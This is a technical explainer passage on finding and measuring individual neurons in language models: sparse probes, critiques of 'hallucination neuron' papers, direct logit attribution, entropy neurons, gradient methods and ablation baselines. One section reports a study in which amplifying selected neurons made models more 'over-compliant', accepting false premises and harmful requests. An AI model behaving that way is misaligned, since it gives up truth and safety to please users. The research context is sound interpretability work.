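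In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that many compound words are spread over several neurons, each of which responds to many phrases. In middle layers, they found single neurons that seem dedicated to one context, such as French text or Go code. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, mainly for programming languages and facts about people, while the number used for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size.

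A probe that fails with one neuron and succeeds with three doesn't necessarily show superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for living female soccer players. A model could have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, each with a single clear meaning, and a probe would still need all three.

### Two nearly identical neurons

Neuron C in the invented example separates plural from singular subjects perfectly. Suppose the model has a fifth neuron, E, whose activation always equals C's. The probe score then depends on their two weights only through the sum. If the best sum is 2, the probe would make the same predictions with a weight of 2 on C alone, 2 on E alone, or 1 on each.

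The L1 penalty is also the same for every split, because 2 + 0 = 1 + 1. The L2 penalty is 4 if one neuron has all the weight and 2 if they share it equally, so L2 always divides the weight evenly. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved more generally that in regression, identical variables receive identical weights under L2 and the L1 problem has no unique solution.

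In practice, two neurons are rarely exact copies, and a tiny difference between them determines which one L1 selects. If E's activation is always 1% higher than C's, a weight of 1.98 on E has the same effect as a weight of 2 on C. L1 therefore gives all the weight to E, while L2 gives 1.00 to E and 0.99 to C. If C fit slightly better in another sample of prompts, L1 would select C and drop E.

A probe weight therefore doesn't measure a neuron's importance. Under L1, C can have a weight of zero despite its perfect AUROC. Under L2, its weight depends on how many near-copies it has. If there were ten identical neurons, each would get a weight of 0.2 instead of 2. A neuron can also get a large weight without carrying any information about the concept. Suppose one neuron's activation is the length of the sentence, plus 2 if the subject is plural, and a second neuron's activation is just the length.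 Subtracting the second from the first gives 2 for plural subjects and 0 otherwise, so a probe can give the second neuron a weight as large as the first neuron's, with the opposite sign.

Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. It still sets many weights to zero but tends to keep or drop strongly correlated variables as a group. It can also select more variables than there are observations, which L1 alone cannot do in linear regression.

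### The claim about hallucination neurons

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible answer that is false. Gurnee and colleagues had already searched for a "falsehood" neuron using true and false statements of fact, but had not found one. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a much sparser signal. They asked models questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. For each neuron, they recorded the length of the vector it added to the residual stream, divided by the length of the whole MLP block's output. This ratio ignores the vector's direction, so it doesn't show which tokens' logits the neuron raises. They trained an L1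 probe to detect the wrong answers and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

The paper makes three claims:

- Fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations, including on other datasets.
- These neurons help cause "over-compliance", a tendency to go along with the user at the expense of truth or safety.
- They arise in pre-training, before developers train the model to follow instructions.

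To test the first claim, Gao and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on an equal number of random neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on about 35 selected neurons reached 76.9% accuracy on TriviaQA, against 62.0% for random ones. The selected neurons did better in almost every comparison across six models, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did worse on questions about invented things (43.1% against 50.6%).

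For the second, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The evidence for the third is that the probes still predicted errors in the base models, which had not had instruction training.

Gao and colleagues interpret each weight as its neuron's contribution to the log-odds of a hallucination. That is true of the probe, but the near-identical neurons above show why it doesn't carry over to the model. They also chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons suppressed, so the selection wasn't based on prediction alone.

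### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They used TriviaQA, the biomedical questions of BioASQ and the web questions of NQ-Open. They labelled a question "faithful" if all ten of the model's answers contained the correct one and "hallucinated" if none did. Because they counted refusals as incorrect, a question that the model answered with "I don't know" ten times would also be labelled "hallucinated". Gao and colleagues had ruled this out.

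Prediction worked well on two of the three datasets. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, eight gave 0.974 on BioASQ and four gave 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma scored 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612 on the same datasets, in that order. Cavus and colleagues say that their margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original margins, but the two sets of margins are not comparable because theirs are AUROC minus 0.5 and the original ones are the gain in accuracy over random neurons.

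They then applied five diagnostics to test whether the probe had found *the* neurons for hallucination. Two use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons two selections share by the number that appear in either.

| Diagnostic | Procedure | Cause for concern | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation | Look for unselected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with a selected one, in either direction | More than about 30% of selected neurons have such a partner | 7 of 10 (TriviaQA), 8 of 8 (BioASQ), 4 of 4 (NQ-Open) |
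| 2. Bootstrap | Refit on five random resamples of the training data | Mean Jaccard below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| 3. L1 against L2 | Compare the selection with the same number of top neurons from an L2 probe | Overlap below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| 4. Control neurons | Suppress the selected neurons, then random ones from the same layers | No effect beyond that of random neurons | See below |
| 5. Other data and models | Repeat the search and compare the selections | Mean Jaccard at or near zero | 0.286 (TriviaQA and BioASQ), 0.077 (TriviaQA and NQ-Open), 0 (BioASQ and NQ-Open) |

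The TriviaQA results for the first three diagnostics, and the comparisons between datasets, use a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a highly correlated partner that the probe left out. This fits the example of C and E, but the paper gives no figure for ordinary neurons, many of which may have such partners too.

The bootstrap result is the most direct evidence that the selection depends on chance. A Jaccard index of 0.47 means that two selections of ten neurons share about six. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found almost the same value, 0.467, when they retrained probes on five other models with different random seeds. They took it to confirm a genuine signal, whereas Cavus and colleagues treat such values as a warning. Both readings are reasonable. Two random selections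 of ten from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never overlap, so the probe is clearly responding to something in the data, but about four of the ten neurons change from one fit to the next.

The fifth diagnostic gives a similar result. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections share four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appears in all three selections. Cavus and colleagues single out neuron 4146 in layer 16 as a candidate for further tests. This neuron also appears in MedGemma's selection for BioASQ. They describe their cut-offs as rules of thumb.

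### What suppression adds

For the fourth diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues zeroed or doubled the selected neurons' activations and measured accuracy on 500 questions.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

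Suppressing the nine selected neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4 points, so only 1.0 point, or five questions in 500, is specific to the selection. Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model, not with random suppression.

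The MedGemma result makes such a small difference harder to trust, because suppressing the selected neurons in that model lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8 points. If the selected neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have made the models more accurate, but both models became less accurate. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy. At most, the experiment shows a slight effect on the models' answers, and it doesn't support the original claim that these neurons produce hallucinations.

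Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is well within chance. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result on over-compliance, which is a different behaviour from making factual errors.

Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether a probe trained in one domain works in another. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. They conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons. But their six tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, and they count every mistake on these tasks as a hallucination. The label's meaning therefore changes between domains, which could explain much of the drop. When Cavus and colleagues tested probes across three question-answering datasets, AUROCs ranged from 0.626 to 0.868.

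Keeping only the neurons that a probe selects repeatedly is a partial remedy for unstable selections. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* to study errors in citations written by Qwen2.5-32B. They fitted an elastic net to 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that it selected in more than 60% of the fits. Between 30 and 224 of the model's about 1.77 million neurons remained for each part of a citation, such as the title or the year, and none remained when the labels were shuffled.

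Setting the stable neurons for titles to zero raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Suppression also made authors more accurate, but made years and venues less accurate. Each condition covered only about 100 citations, so the gain for titles is six or seven citations. Repeated selection protects against choosing neurons because of chance variation in the sample, but it doesn't rule out that another group of neurons carries the same information.

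### How far ranking methods agree

If a concept had one correct set of neurons, different methods should find roughly the same set. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether six methods do so on BERT and two related models. Its "neurons" are the 768 numbers in each layer's output vector, and its concepts are mostly grammatical, such as parts of speech.

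In BERT, the top neurons of the L1 and elastic-net probes overlapped by up to 64%. Ranking neurons by the difference in mean activation, which requires no probe, gave overlaps of up to 66% with the elastic net and 55% with L1. Random selections overlapped with the others by less than 3%. However, the L2 ranking shared at most 29% of its top neurons with any other method, so an L2 comparison would fail Cavus and colleagues' 50% cut-off even for ordinary grammatical concepts. Their third diagnostic is therefore weaker evidence against the hallucination neurons than the bootstrap is.

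Fan and colleagues propose agreement between ranking methods as a measure of quality because accuracy distinguishes poorly between selections. In BERT, a classifier using 100 random neurons identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% for neurons that the ranking methods chose. However, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods with a shared bias will agree with one another even if they are wrong.

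A more direct check is to remove the selected neurons and train the probe again. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeating this to find important neurons that the first probe left out as redundant. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first group was sufficient but not necessary.

In the hallucination studies, the neurons selected in Gemma for NQ-Open and BioASQ did not overlap, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open ranked BioASQ answers with an AUROC of 0.809. A successful sparse probe supports the claim that its neurons are enough to predict the label with the measured accuracy on similar inputs, but not the claim that they are the model's neurons for the concept, because a different group may predict the label too.

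## Measuring a neuron's direct contribution to a logit

A researcher can measure how a neuron affects the choice between " are" and " is" by combining the neuron's activation with the model's weights instead of fitting a probe.

### Deriving the formula

The final stream is the starting vector plus the output of every block, and each MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons plus a fixed bias vector. The final stream therefore contains one term for every neuron in every layer, equal to the neuron's activation times its output weights.

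The model then normalises the stream:

normalised stream = gain × (stream − mean) / scale + shift

The mean and the scale (the standard deviation) come from this stream, while the gain and the shift are vectors learned in training. Llama models use a simpler version without the mean and the shift. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised stream with the token's unembedding vector, which is its column in the unembedding matrix.

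The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so a researcher can subtract the mean and multiply by the gain separately for each term. The scale is a single number, so dividing the whole sum by it is the same as dividing each term. For one neuron, this gives

direct contribution = activation × [gain × (output weights − their mean)] · unembedding vector / scale

Everything in the formula except the activation is the neuron's per-unit weight, the amount one unit of activation adds to the logit. The model's logit is exactly the sum of all the neurons' contributions, the matching terms for the attention heads, starting vector and biases, and a constant from the shift. The formula covers only the neuron's direct effect on the logit and leaves out its effects through later layers.

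Suppose the stream has four numbers, subtracting the unembedding vector of " is" from that of " are" gives (1, −1, 2, 0), every gain is 1 and the scale is 4. If neuron C from the invented example has output weights of (1, −1, 0, 0), their mean is zero and the dot product is 1 + 1 = 2. Dividing by the scale gives a per-unit weight of 0.5. If neuron A has output weights of (1, 1, 0, −2), the dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. For the same activation, neuron A adds a longer vector to the stream than C does, but that vector has no direct effect on the choice between the two verbs.

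### Which output to explain

One token's logit is the simplest output to explain. But a neuron that raises every logit equally would look like a large contributor by this measure, even though it doesn't change any token's probability.

A logit difference avoids this problem. A neuron's contribution to the difference is its contribution to " are" minus its contribution to " is", so anything it adds equally to both logits cancels. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses such differences to explain why a model predicts one word rather than a specific alternative, such as "has" rather than "have". The choice of alternative determines what is being explained. A neuron that raises the logits of all verbs equally contributes nothing to " are" minus " is", but it could contribute a lot to " are" minus " table".

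A researcher can also average the logits of several plural verbs and subtract the average for their singular forms. This reduces the influence of quirks of any one pair, which Solinsky and Pakhomov warned about for " is" and " are". The same formula applies because an average of logits is also a sum of contributions.

Probabilities don't split in this way, because the softmax makes each one depend on all the logits. Adding 1 to a token's logit raises the logarithm of its probability by 0.84 if the probability was 10%, but by only 0.07 if it was 90%. A contribution's effect on the probability therefore depends on what the rest of the model adds to the logits.

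### Contributions of the four invented neurons

Suppose the four neurons have per-unit weights of 0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 on logit(" are") − logit(" is"), and that the scale is the same on all ten prompts. Multiplying these weights by the mean activations gives the mean contributions:

| Neuron | Per-unit weight | Mean contribution, plural subject | Mean contribution, singular subject | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
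| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.8 | −0.76 |

B contributes the most on the plural prompts, but it favours " are" almost as strongly when the subject is singular, so very little of its contribution depends on the concept. C has the largest contrast, which is the plural mean minus the singular mean. To link a contribution to a concept, a researcher therefore has to compare inputs with and without the concept, which again requires labels.

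The contrast for D is negative because D is active on singular subjects, where it raises " are", the wrong verb. D cancels most of C's effect. Together, the four neurons favour " are" by 2.54 on plural prompts and 2.30 on singular ones, a contrast of only 0.24. Ranking neurons by the absolute size of their contributions would hide this cancellation.

The formula also measures each contribution from an activation of zero. Using B's average activation over all ten prompts as the baseline instead gives a contribution of 0.05 on plural prompts and −0.05 on singular ones. This baseline suits a neuron like B, which is always active. The contrast between plural and singular prompts is 0.1 with either baseline.

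Real models contain neurons that could behave like B. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One of them, in the last layer of Pythia 410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Because " is" is more common than " are", such a neuron would favour " are" whatever the subject.

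### Projecting the weights onto the vocabulary

A researcher can also leave out the activation and multiply a neuron's output weights by the whole unembedding matrix. This vocabulary projection gives one number for each token. When its activation is positive, the neuron most promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and most suppresses those with the lowest. The projection requires no input text, so a researcher can compute it once for every neuron.

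Geva and colleagues made this approach popular in 2022, when they argued that MLP layers build predictions by promoting sets of related tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, revised this picture. They studied five versions of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting weights, and found three common patterns in the projections:

- Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
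- Suppression neurons lower such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

The kurtosis and skew of the projection identify the first two kinds of neuron automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have values far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether those values are above or below the rest. Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the model onwards, until suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. The pattern was almost the same in all five versions and in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that late MLP layers suppress concepts as well as promote them.

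The suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons are active when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they work with prediction neurons to produce a better-calibrated estimate. Activity in a neuron that lowers the logits of years can therefore be a good sign that the next token is a year.

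Many neurons have less tidy projections because their output weights mix several concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate these concepts with ROTATE, which searches near the neuron's weights for a vector whose projection has high kurtosis. It then masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times in all. They call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

To test the channels, they removed one from a neuron's output weights, inserted the remaining vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat words, and counted the tokens the model wrote. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent on average. Removing a different channel of the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average, though with wide variation. The channels therefore separate the concepts well in the weights. However, the model cannot use them separately, because the activation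 multiplies the whole output vector. A neuron with one channel for basketball and another for schools promotes both whenever its activation is positive.

A projection shows how a neuron would affect the logits if it were active, while its contribution also depends on how active it is on a given input. In the invented example, C and D have similar per-unit weights, 0.5 and 0.4, but C is active on plural subjects and D on singular ones. In gated models, a negative activation also swaps the tokens a neuron promotes with those it suppresses.

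Still, a projection can help find neurons that matter. In *ACE*, a paper on a method for editing facts in language models, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". When they removed 27 neurons whose most promoted tokens included the correct answer, accuracy over 1,000 samples fell to 3.2%. When they instead removed 27 other neurons that scored high on the paper's measure of importance but didn't promote the answer, accuracy was still 59.4%. The gap is large, but it comes from a single prompt. Removing neurons also changes later layers, so the experiment doesn't isolate their direct contributions.

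### Large weights and important weights

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues tested whether the largest weights are the most important, as one might assume without activations. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, or one connection between two units. They ranked the weights of image classifiers by size, then set each weight to zero in turn and ranked them again by how much accuracy fell.

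At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by importance, compared with 10% expected by chance, so most of the high-weight "neurons" were not the important ones.

As a group, however, the largest weights matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues changed one tenth of the weights at a time by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, or by multiplying or dividing by a fixed factor. In the network ResNet-18, adding the same small number to each of the largest weights lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points on one set of photographs, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. The largest tenth was the most sensitive in 15 of the 16 combinations of network, dataset and operation. When they also removed weights and retrained the network, they traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the largest 0.1%.

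The low overlap could partly be noise. Setting one weight to zero in a large network hardly changes its accuracy, so the importance ranking is unreliable, which would bring the measured overlap closer to 10% whatever the true overlap is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is most reliable for their smallest network. The result also applies only indirectly to language models, where each neuron has hundreds or thousands of output weights. But the formula gives the same reason for caution about judging a neuron by the size of its weights, because its contribution to a logit also depends on their direction and on the activation.

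### Greater-than and plural nouns

Researchers have applied the formula to real neurons in two studies of GPT-2-era models. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A valid continuation is a number above 32. On average, the model gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

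Hanna and colleagues studied the MLP block they call MLP 10, which affects this task mostly through its direct path to the logits. For each of its 3,072 neurons, they replaced the direct contribution with the one from a prompt whose start year ended in 01. Every end year after 01 is valid for that prompt, so the replacement removes the information about the real start year. For most neurons, the replacement barely changed the model's performance.

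They then multiplied the activations of the most important neurons by their vocabulary projections, which showed how much each neuron raised the logit of each end year for each start year. None of these neurons computes "greater than" alone, because the correct cut-off changes with the start year. A neuron's output weights give it one fixed pattern over the end years, and its activation can only scale or reverse that pattern.

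Two neurons are enough to produce a moving cut-off. In an invented example, each unit of neuron P's activation changes the logits of end years in the 20s, 50s and 80s by −1, +1 and +1, and each unit of neuron Q's activation changes them by 0, −2 and 0.

| Start year | Activation of P | Activation of Q | 20s | 50s | 80s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1730 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1760 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

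The sum is right in both cases, although P alone would favour the 50s even after 1760, and Q never favours any year. In GPT-2, the ten most important neurons of MLP 10 together produced a rough version of "greater than", and adding more neurons made it sharper. Checking whether each neuron alone gives the right answer would therefore have missed how the model does the task.

Ferrando and colleagues found neurons with simpler roles in grammar. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the logit difference between the correct and incorrect word, averaged over many sentences. A few neurons consistently favoured the correct word. Neuron 3038 favoured plural nouns after "these" or "those", and neuron 383 favoured singular nouns after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Neuron 2187 favoured singular verbs after singular subjects in two datasets.

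Unlike Hanna and colleagues, they didn't alter these neurons to check the effect. Their formula also multiplies the output weights directly by the unembedding vectors, without the final normalisation. Dividing by its scale would change all the contributions on a given input by the same factor, so their order would stay the same. The learned gain could change the order, however, unless they had already multiplied it into the unembedding matrix, as researchers often do.

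### The final normalisation

The main technical limit of the formula is that it treats the scale as a fixed number. The scale is the standard deviation of the whole final stream, so it depends on every neuron, including the one under study. Treating it as fixed makes the split exact for the input at hand, but the scale changes when the input changes or when someone removes a neuron.

A neuron's contribution can differ between prompts because of the scale alone. If the scale is 10 on one prompt and 12 on another, a neuron with the same activation on both contributes a sixth less on the second. Using one average scale for all prompts removes this problem, but the contributions then no longer add up exactly to each prompt's logits.

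The scale also matters when a researcher uses a contribution to predict what would happen without the neuron. For a neuron in the last layer, and leaving aside the constant from the shift, the logit difference after setting its activation to zero is

new difference = (old difference − direct contribution) × old scale / new scale

The correction is usually small. For example, " are" might lead by 3.0, with the neuron contributing 1.0 of that. If removing the neuron lowers the scale from 10 to 9.9, the new difference is 2.02, instead of the 2.0 given by simple subtraction.

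For some neurons, though, the correction accounts for the entire effect. Suppose " are" leads " is" by 3.0 and the scale is 10. A neuron then becomes active and adds a large vector whose direct contribution to every logit is zero. The vector still increases the spread of the numbers in the stream, which raises the scale to 12. The model now divides every other contribution by 12 instead of 10, so the lead falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and the odds in favour of " are" drop from about 20 to 1 to about 12 to 1. A table of direct contributions would show zero for the neuron that caused the change and slightly smaller numbers for all the others.

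Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron like this in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It stood out because its output weights were the 15th largest in the model, but its projection was the flattest of any neuron. Training penalised large weights, so a neuron that did nothing should have ended up with small ones. When they fixed its activation at higher and higher values, the scale rose sharply and the probabilities became more even, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron, since entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. A second neuron, with output weights pointing almost the opposite way, made the model more confident.

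These tests forced the neurons to take chosen values, whereas Stolfo and colleagues measured what entropy neurons do on ordinary text. They replaced a neuron's activation in the last layer of GPT-2 small with its average and recorded how much the model's loss changed, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen. No layers follow this one, so the scale accounts for the whole gap between the two measurements. The gap was not significant for 100 randomly chosen neurons but was large for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the loss changed only a small fraction as much with the scale frozen as with it free.

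The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in it to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. They found the same kind of neuron in several other models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

Entropy neurons seem to work as a hedge against confident mistakes. One in GPT-2 small slightly raised the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented much larger losses when the model was confidently wrong. It was especially active on repeated text, where models' predictions become very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues reduced its activation on the repeated text to its level on the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions there fell by up to 70%.

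An entropy neuron would almost never rank high by direct contribution, however strongly it affects the model's confidence. A simple check for last-layer neurons is to recompute the final normalisation after changing the activation, as Stolfo and colleagues did. If the resulting change in the logits differs much from the direct contribution, the neuron acts mainly through the normalisation scale.

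### The "strict linearity" theorem

A theorem in *ACE* seems to rule out this problem. Yang and colleagues state that each neuron's contribution to a logit is "strictly additive and independent of other neurons". They prove this by expanding the final stream into a sum and taking the dot product of each term with the token's unembedding vector, as in the derivation above.

But the proof defines the logit as the dot product of the unembedding vector with the final stream, leaving out the final normalisation. Both models in the paper, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, normalise the stream before computing the logits, so the theorem holds for them only if the normalisation scale is frozen. Under the theorem, activating the invented entropy neuron would leave the logit difference at 3.0, but the difference falls to 2.5.

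The word "independent" is also too strong because the proof treats every activation as given, although changing a neuron in an early layer can change the activations of neurons in later layers. The theorem shows only that the contributions add up for a single input with all activations and the scale held fixed.

Yang and colleagues rank neurons by the change in the log-probability of the correct token, not by this contribution. They show that this score is only approximately additive, for small changes. Their experimental results don't depend on this theorem being exact, but the theorem can't justify adding up the scores of many neurons when the total change is large.

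The scale is not an obstacle in a model without normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed every normalisation layer from all the GPT-2 models. The text-prediction loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only about 0.03. In the modified models, the formula gives each neuron's exact direct effect, and the entropy neurons are inactive, as expected if they work through the scale. But a neuron's contribution may differ between the modified and original models, so researchers still need to check the scale in ordinary models.

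## Measuring effects that pass through later layers

The direct formula leaves out a neuron's effects on the logits through later neurons and attention heads, and some neurons have no other effect. Only components at the last position add to the stream that becomes the next token's logits, so a neuron that is active on "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" contributes nothing directly to the choice of verb. It can still determine the verb if an attention head copies its signal to the last position.

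*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes its definitions from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when everything after it can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the component keeps its original value but the others take the values they would have had after the change.

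In the invented example, neuron A has a per-unit weight of zero. Suppose A feeds a later neuron, which adds 0.3 to logit(" are") − logit(" is") for each unit of A's activation. A's mean activation on plural prompts is 2.0, so removing A lowers this logit difference by 0.6. Neuron C contributes 1.0 directly, but suppose a later component restores 0.4 when C is removed. Removing C then also lowers the difference by 0.6.

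| Neuron | Direct contribution | Through later layers | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Ranked by direct contribution, C is far ahead of A. Ranked by total effect, they are equal.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Measuring a total effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for each neuron. On pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues needed one to two seconds to test one set of neurons on their evaluation prompts. At that rate, testing all 131,000 neurons one at a time at a single position would take 36 to 73 hours. Gradient methods estimate all 131,000 effects together in a minute or two.

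The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes very slightly and later layers respond. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train networks, finds this rate for every neuron in one backward pass. The simplest score is

gradient score = (activation − baseline) × gradient

The baseline is the value the neuron takes when it is removed. With a baseline of zero, the score is the gradient times the activation, which for A is 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. The score assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the current activation and the baseline. That is true in this example, so the score is correct.

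Nonlinearities violate that assumption. Suppose the later neuron doesn't respond to A until A's activation passes 1, and then adds 0.6 to the logit for each unit above 1. At an activation of 2.0, removing A lowers the logit by 0.6. But the gradient there is also 0.6, so multiplying it by the activation gives a score of 1.2, twice the real effect.

Integrated gradients deals with this by computing the gradient at several steps between the baseline and the actual activation:

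integrated-gradient score = (activation − baseline) × average gradient along the way

In the example, the gradient is 0 over the first half of the path and 0.6 over the second half, so the average is 0.3 and the score is 0.6. Ten evenly spaced steps give exactly this score, but three steps give 0.8, so greater accuracy requires more backward passes. With enough steps, the score for a single neuron equals the effect of removing it. This may not hold for each neuron when researchers change many neurons together to save time.

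RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It uses the same formula as the gradient score, but takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model that holds three things fixed on each prompt:

- the attention weights, which set how much each head takes from each earlier position
- the scale in every normalisation step
- the factor by which each nonlinearity multiplies its input

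SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama models, illustrates the last of these. It multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. At an input of 1, the factor and the output are both 0.73, but the slope is 0.93. An ordinary gradient score would therefore attribute 0.93 to the input, while RelP attributes 0.73, matching the output.

Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the neuron outputs 6, but the gradient method counts 3 × 2 once for each factor, giving 12. RelP halves the result. Arora and colleagues show that this "half rule" preserves the scores' total as they pass back through a gated MLP.

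*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with real interventions on 100 prompts in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. RelP matched the interventions more closely than the ordinary gradient score did, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks, which are much larger components than neurons. RelP misses effects that pass through the quantities it holds fixed. A neuron gets no score for changing which word a head attends to, and an entropy neuron, which works through the final normalisation scale, gets a score near zero.

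| Method | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | The output changes at a constant rate down to the baseline | One backward pass for all neurons |
| RelP | Attention weights, scales and nonlinearity factors stay fixed | One modified backward pass for all neurons |
| Integrated gradients | The steps are fine enough, and moving neurons together doesn't matter | Usually 8 to 10 backward passes |
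| Ablation or patching | Nothing about how the output changes on the way to the baseline | One run per neuron or group |

For pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues report about 40 seconds for RelP and about two minutes for integrated gradients, on 400 examples at one position.

### Ablation, patching and the choice of baseline

Ablation and patching measure the total effect by making the change:

total effect = output with the original activation − output with the baseline activation

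Ablation uses zero or an average as the baseline. Patching uses the neuron's activation on another prompt, preferably one that differs only in the concept. The table shows how the choice of baseline changes the results for the four invented neurons on plural prompts. Its values hold if all effects are proportional to the activation and B and D affect the logits only directly.

| Neuron | Baseline of zero | Average over all ten prompts | Mean on singular prompts |
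|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| B | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.04 | −0.38 | −0.76 |

With a baseline of zero, neuron B has the largest effect and D has almost none. When the singular prompts are the baseline, D has the largest effect and B the smallest. As with direct contributions, comparing with singular prompts isolates what depends on grammatical number, but it requires matched pairs of prompts.

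*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these baselines on one scale. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its activation on the original prompt, −1 sets it to its activation on the partner prompt, and 0 is halfway between them. Setting A to zero on a plural prompt is a dose of about −1.1, just past its singular value. For B, whose two means are 1.5 and 1.4, it is a dose of −29, far outside the neuron's normal range in the example. Zero ablation can therefore be a mild change for one neuron and an extreme one for another. Replacing the activation with an average avoids such extremes for most prompts, but when a neuron's activations on the two prompts of a pair are nearly the same, an average even slightly away from their midpoint is a large dose.

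### Self-repair

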